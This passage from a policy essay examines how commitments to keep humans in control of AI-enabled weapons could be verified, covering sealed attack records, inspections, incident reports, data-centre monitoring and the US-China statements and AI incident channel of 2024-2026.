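The scheme deals with the conflict between openness and safety, because anyone who stole the body's database would get only meaningless characters. The body would also need to check only a small share of the attacks. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks in a year and no person chose the target in 100 of them. If the body examines 300 attacks at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100.

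That calculation assumes the army registered all its weapons and recorded all its attacks, which a cheating army would not do. The body could look for signs of unrecorded attacks, such as reactions too fast for a person or more groups of drones than the army has operators to fly. A hash also shows only that nobody altered a record after sealing it, so it would not reveal that an army had staged a video beforehand.

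The scheme has a more basic limitation for the promises considered here, because it was designed to show that a person chose the target. If a drone were jammed, the scheme could confirm that an operator had picked its target, but not that anyone could still have called the drone back.

If jamming has cut the link when the weapon strikes, the control station cannot send its code, so an army that complied may lack proof. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending the weapon's data to the control station immediately beforehand, but that also requires a working link.

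Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces routinely record remote-controlled attacks. This is convincing for a large drone that returns to base, but an army that buys small one-way drones by the million would be more hesitant to add a tamper-proof box to each. Altmann also says the scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

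The same technique might help with retesting. A state could give an outside body the hash of each software version it had tested, and an inspector could later check whether a drone in a depot carried one of those versions without reading the code. But the check depends on the drone reporting its software accurately, and the army being inspected would have built or bought the part that does the reporting.

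### Demonstrations, inspections and incident reports

Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states exchange information about their forces and allow inspections and observers at exercises. Altmann proposes extending such arrangements to armed drones, with photographs and measurements of each type, visits to bases and observers at manoeuvres. Observers who saw a crew recall 50 drones in succession would have good evidence that the recall function existed and that the crew could use it. They would learn less about how the drones behave in combat, and the host would probably decline to demonstrate what happens under jamming.

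Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, also want routine inspections where states develop, make, test and store remotely operated weapons. Inspectors could confirm that a faulty model had left a base, or that glass boxes were in place, but they would learn little about software.

A state gives up less secrecy by exchanging test procedures, because it can describe how it tests a drone against jamming without disclosing the results. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews*, a study for SIPRI, that states should share more about how they review weapons, since testing autonomous systems takes money and expertise and cooperation could reduce the cost. Other states could learn from an exchange that an army knew how to test its drones properly, but not whether it had done so.

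Incident reports have the opposite weakness, since they reveal real failures but only those a state admits. Suppose two armies each have ten serious failures a year, and one reports eight while the other reports none. The army that reports eight will look much worse, and other governments will reward the silent one unless they account for the difference in reporting.

### Chips, data centres and interviews

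Since 2025 researchers have produced detailed plans for checking agreements on the most powerful AI models, but these plans may not work for weapons. Companies train the models on thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, so inspectors have something to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states jointly monitor the entrances of data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants, and put cameras inside to detect anyone adding or removing chips. It rates monitoring the entrances as highly feasible within two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes tracking chips through the supply chain, but warns that the security built into today's chips would probably not stop a determined state.

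These plans would do little to verify limits on AI in weapons. A program that recognises trucks is much smaller than a frontier model, and an army can train it on a modest number of chips and run it on one. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a single Nvidia chip. Inspectors at a data centre would not see such a program, and they could not tell which of a country's many ordinary computers had trained it. The plans are more relevant to a headquarters that uses a large general-purpose model to propose targets. Even then, monitoring the data centre would not show what officers asked the model or how carefully they checked its answers.

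People are a better source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers large-scale development and deployment, suggests confidential channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, which doesn't need the suspected state's cooperation. An engineer who loaded new software onto a drone knows what it does, even if the program is small. The United States discovered parts of Iraq's weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

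Inspectors could interview staff to check compliance, but they might also extract military secrets unrelated to the agreement, so one paper proposes limiting them to a narrow list of agreed questions. Staff can also lie, and reliable lie detectors do not exist. A soldier who told foreign inspectors about classified software in wartime would risk a long prison sentence, and armies are unlikely to give up the power to impose one.

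| Method | Can it be switched off? | Was it retested? | Was it withdrawn? | Useful for a small model on a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Shows contact at the time of attack | Only if extended to software versions | Can reveal later use | Yes, if each weapon carries a box |
| Demonstration | Yes, for the copy shown | No | No | Yes |
| Exchange of test procedures | No | Shows the method only | No | Yes |
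| Incident reports | Can reveal failures | Can reveal a missed test | Can reveal later use | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Hardware only | If the state opens its files | Yes for hardware, hardly for software | Partly |
| Chip tracking and data-centre monitoring | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | If somebody talks | If somebody talks | If somebody talks | Yes |

### Rules that states keep without inspection

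Defenders of the pledges can reply that states regularly obey rules nobody inspects. Gubrud and Altmann, who want strong verification, note that states generally respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance machinery. They add that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely heavily on the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a campaigners' research project that has in effect become their independent verifier.

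The reply is good, but the weapons in these cases are not very valuable to an army, and they leave evidence in their victims. A surgeon can recognise a dumdum wound, and a soldier blinded by a laser can describe what happened. But a drone that keeps operating when jammed is very valuable, and a truck it destroyed looks like any other destroyed truck.

In war, the other side gets some evidence from wreckage, as Ukraine did at Zaporizhzhia. An army that recovers hundreds of drones, some with intact memory, may learn more about the enemy's software than any inspector could in peacetime. It still has to infer what an operator could have done, and it has a strong incentive to announce the worst interpretation. Other governments will discount such claims, as they probably should, unless independent experts can examine the wreckage.

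Verification also matters less where both sides want the same thing. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so a promise to prevent one may be believable without inspectors.

### What the United States and China have said

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine, since neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

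Officials have since repeated the idea in broader terms. After Xi met President Trump in Washington in September 2026, China's account of the meeting said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi used similar words at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

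US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then went further. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that a person must always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the fuller version carried by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika (2026), he added that AI must not be allowed to carry out major military operations autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

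So the commitment expanded from one decision about one kind of weapon to military decisions in general, but became less precise. Launching a nuclear missile on a machine's decision would plainly break the 2024 statement, but it is much less clear what would break Bessent's version. Destroying one truck with a loitering munition is presumably not a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets has taken part in the decision. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, which foresees a possible need for full autonomy, fits his words only if they are read loosely.

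As far as public evidence shows, these statements have not changed any weapon or command system. The United States had already adopted the nuclear rule in 2022, so the 2024 statement did not commit it to anything new. Both countries agreed on the principle, but neither supported the 2025 UN resolution on the subject.

But these statements have changed what each government can say to the other. China's leader has now repeated the general principle to two American presidents from different parties, and a Chinese official who proposed automating launch decisions would have to explain why the country should go back on its leader's word. War on the Rocks adds that when states share expectations about behaviour, a departure can serve as an early warning. That works only if other states can see the departure, and outsiders cannot see inside a nuclear command system.

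The nuclear statement also leaves out much of the danger, because it covers the decision to launch but not the intelligence behind it. War on the Rocks reports that the two countries came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that an AI system had produced. People controlled every weapon throughout, but they could still have made a terrible decision based on that report.

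### The new channel and other confidence-building measures

A direct line between the two governments might have helped in that episode. In September 2026 they agreed to set one up for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology.

War on the Rocks classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower suspicion without proving compliance. The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 they agreed on ways to avoid incidents at sea. But a state can stop cooperating at any time. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia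 announced that it would no longer share information about its forces under the Vienna Document.

The American and Chinese governments have published little about how the AI channel will work. The White House gave no starting date and did not define an incident or list the information each side would share, as the Greek publication InfoCom (2026) pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. He says they would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to mention.

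He and other experts give mostly civilian examples, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round of the dialogue took place within trade talks under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Neither is in charge of military drones. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. That may be useful, but a promise to retest fielded weapons concerns testing after release.

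| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Bearing on fielded weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing national rules, such as Directive 3000.09 | In place for some states | Direct, but shows the rules and not the practice |
| US-China statement on nuclear use | In place since 2024 | Covers one decision |
| US-China AI dialogue | First round held in September; United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese paper, gave 27 November for the next | Little so far |
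| US-China incident channel | Agreed, with no public starting date | Possible, if it covers military accidents |
| US-China exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | Indirect |
| Sharing methods of weapon review | Proposed for wider use by Boulanin | Direct |
| Observers at drone exercises | Proposed by Altmann | Direct |
| Sealed attack records held by an intermediary | Proposed by Altmann as a step before any treaty | Direct |

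The hotline and the sealed records would be more useful together. Suppose an American drone loses its link and hits a Chinese patrol ship. Washington could use the hotline to say within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack, but Beijing would have only Washington's word. If a neutral body held hashes of the drone's records, American officials could hand over the record of the attack, and Chinese experts could confirm that nobody had edited it since. They would still have to trust that the record was accurate when the drone made it.
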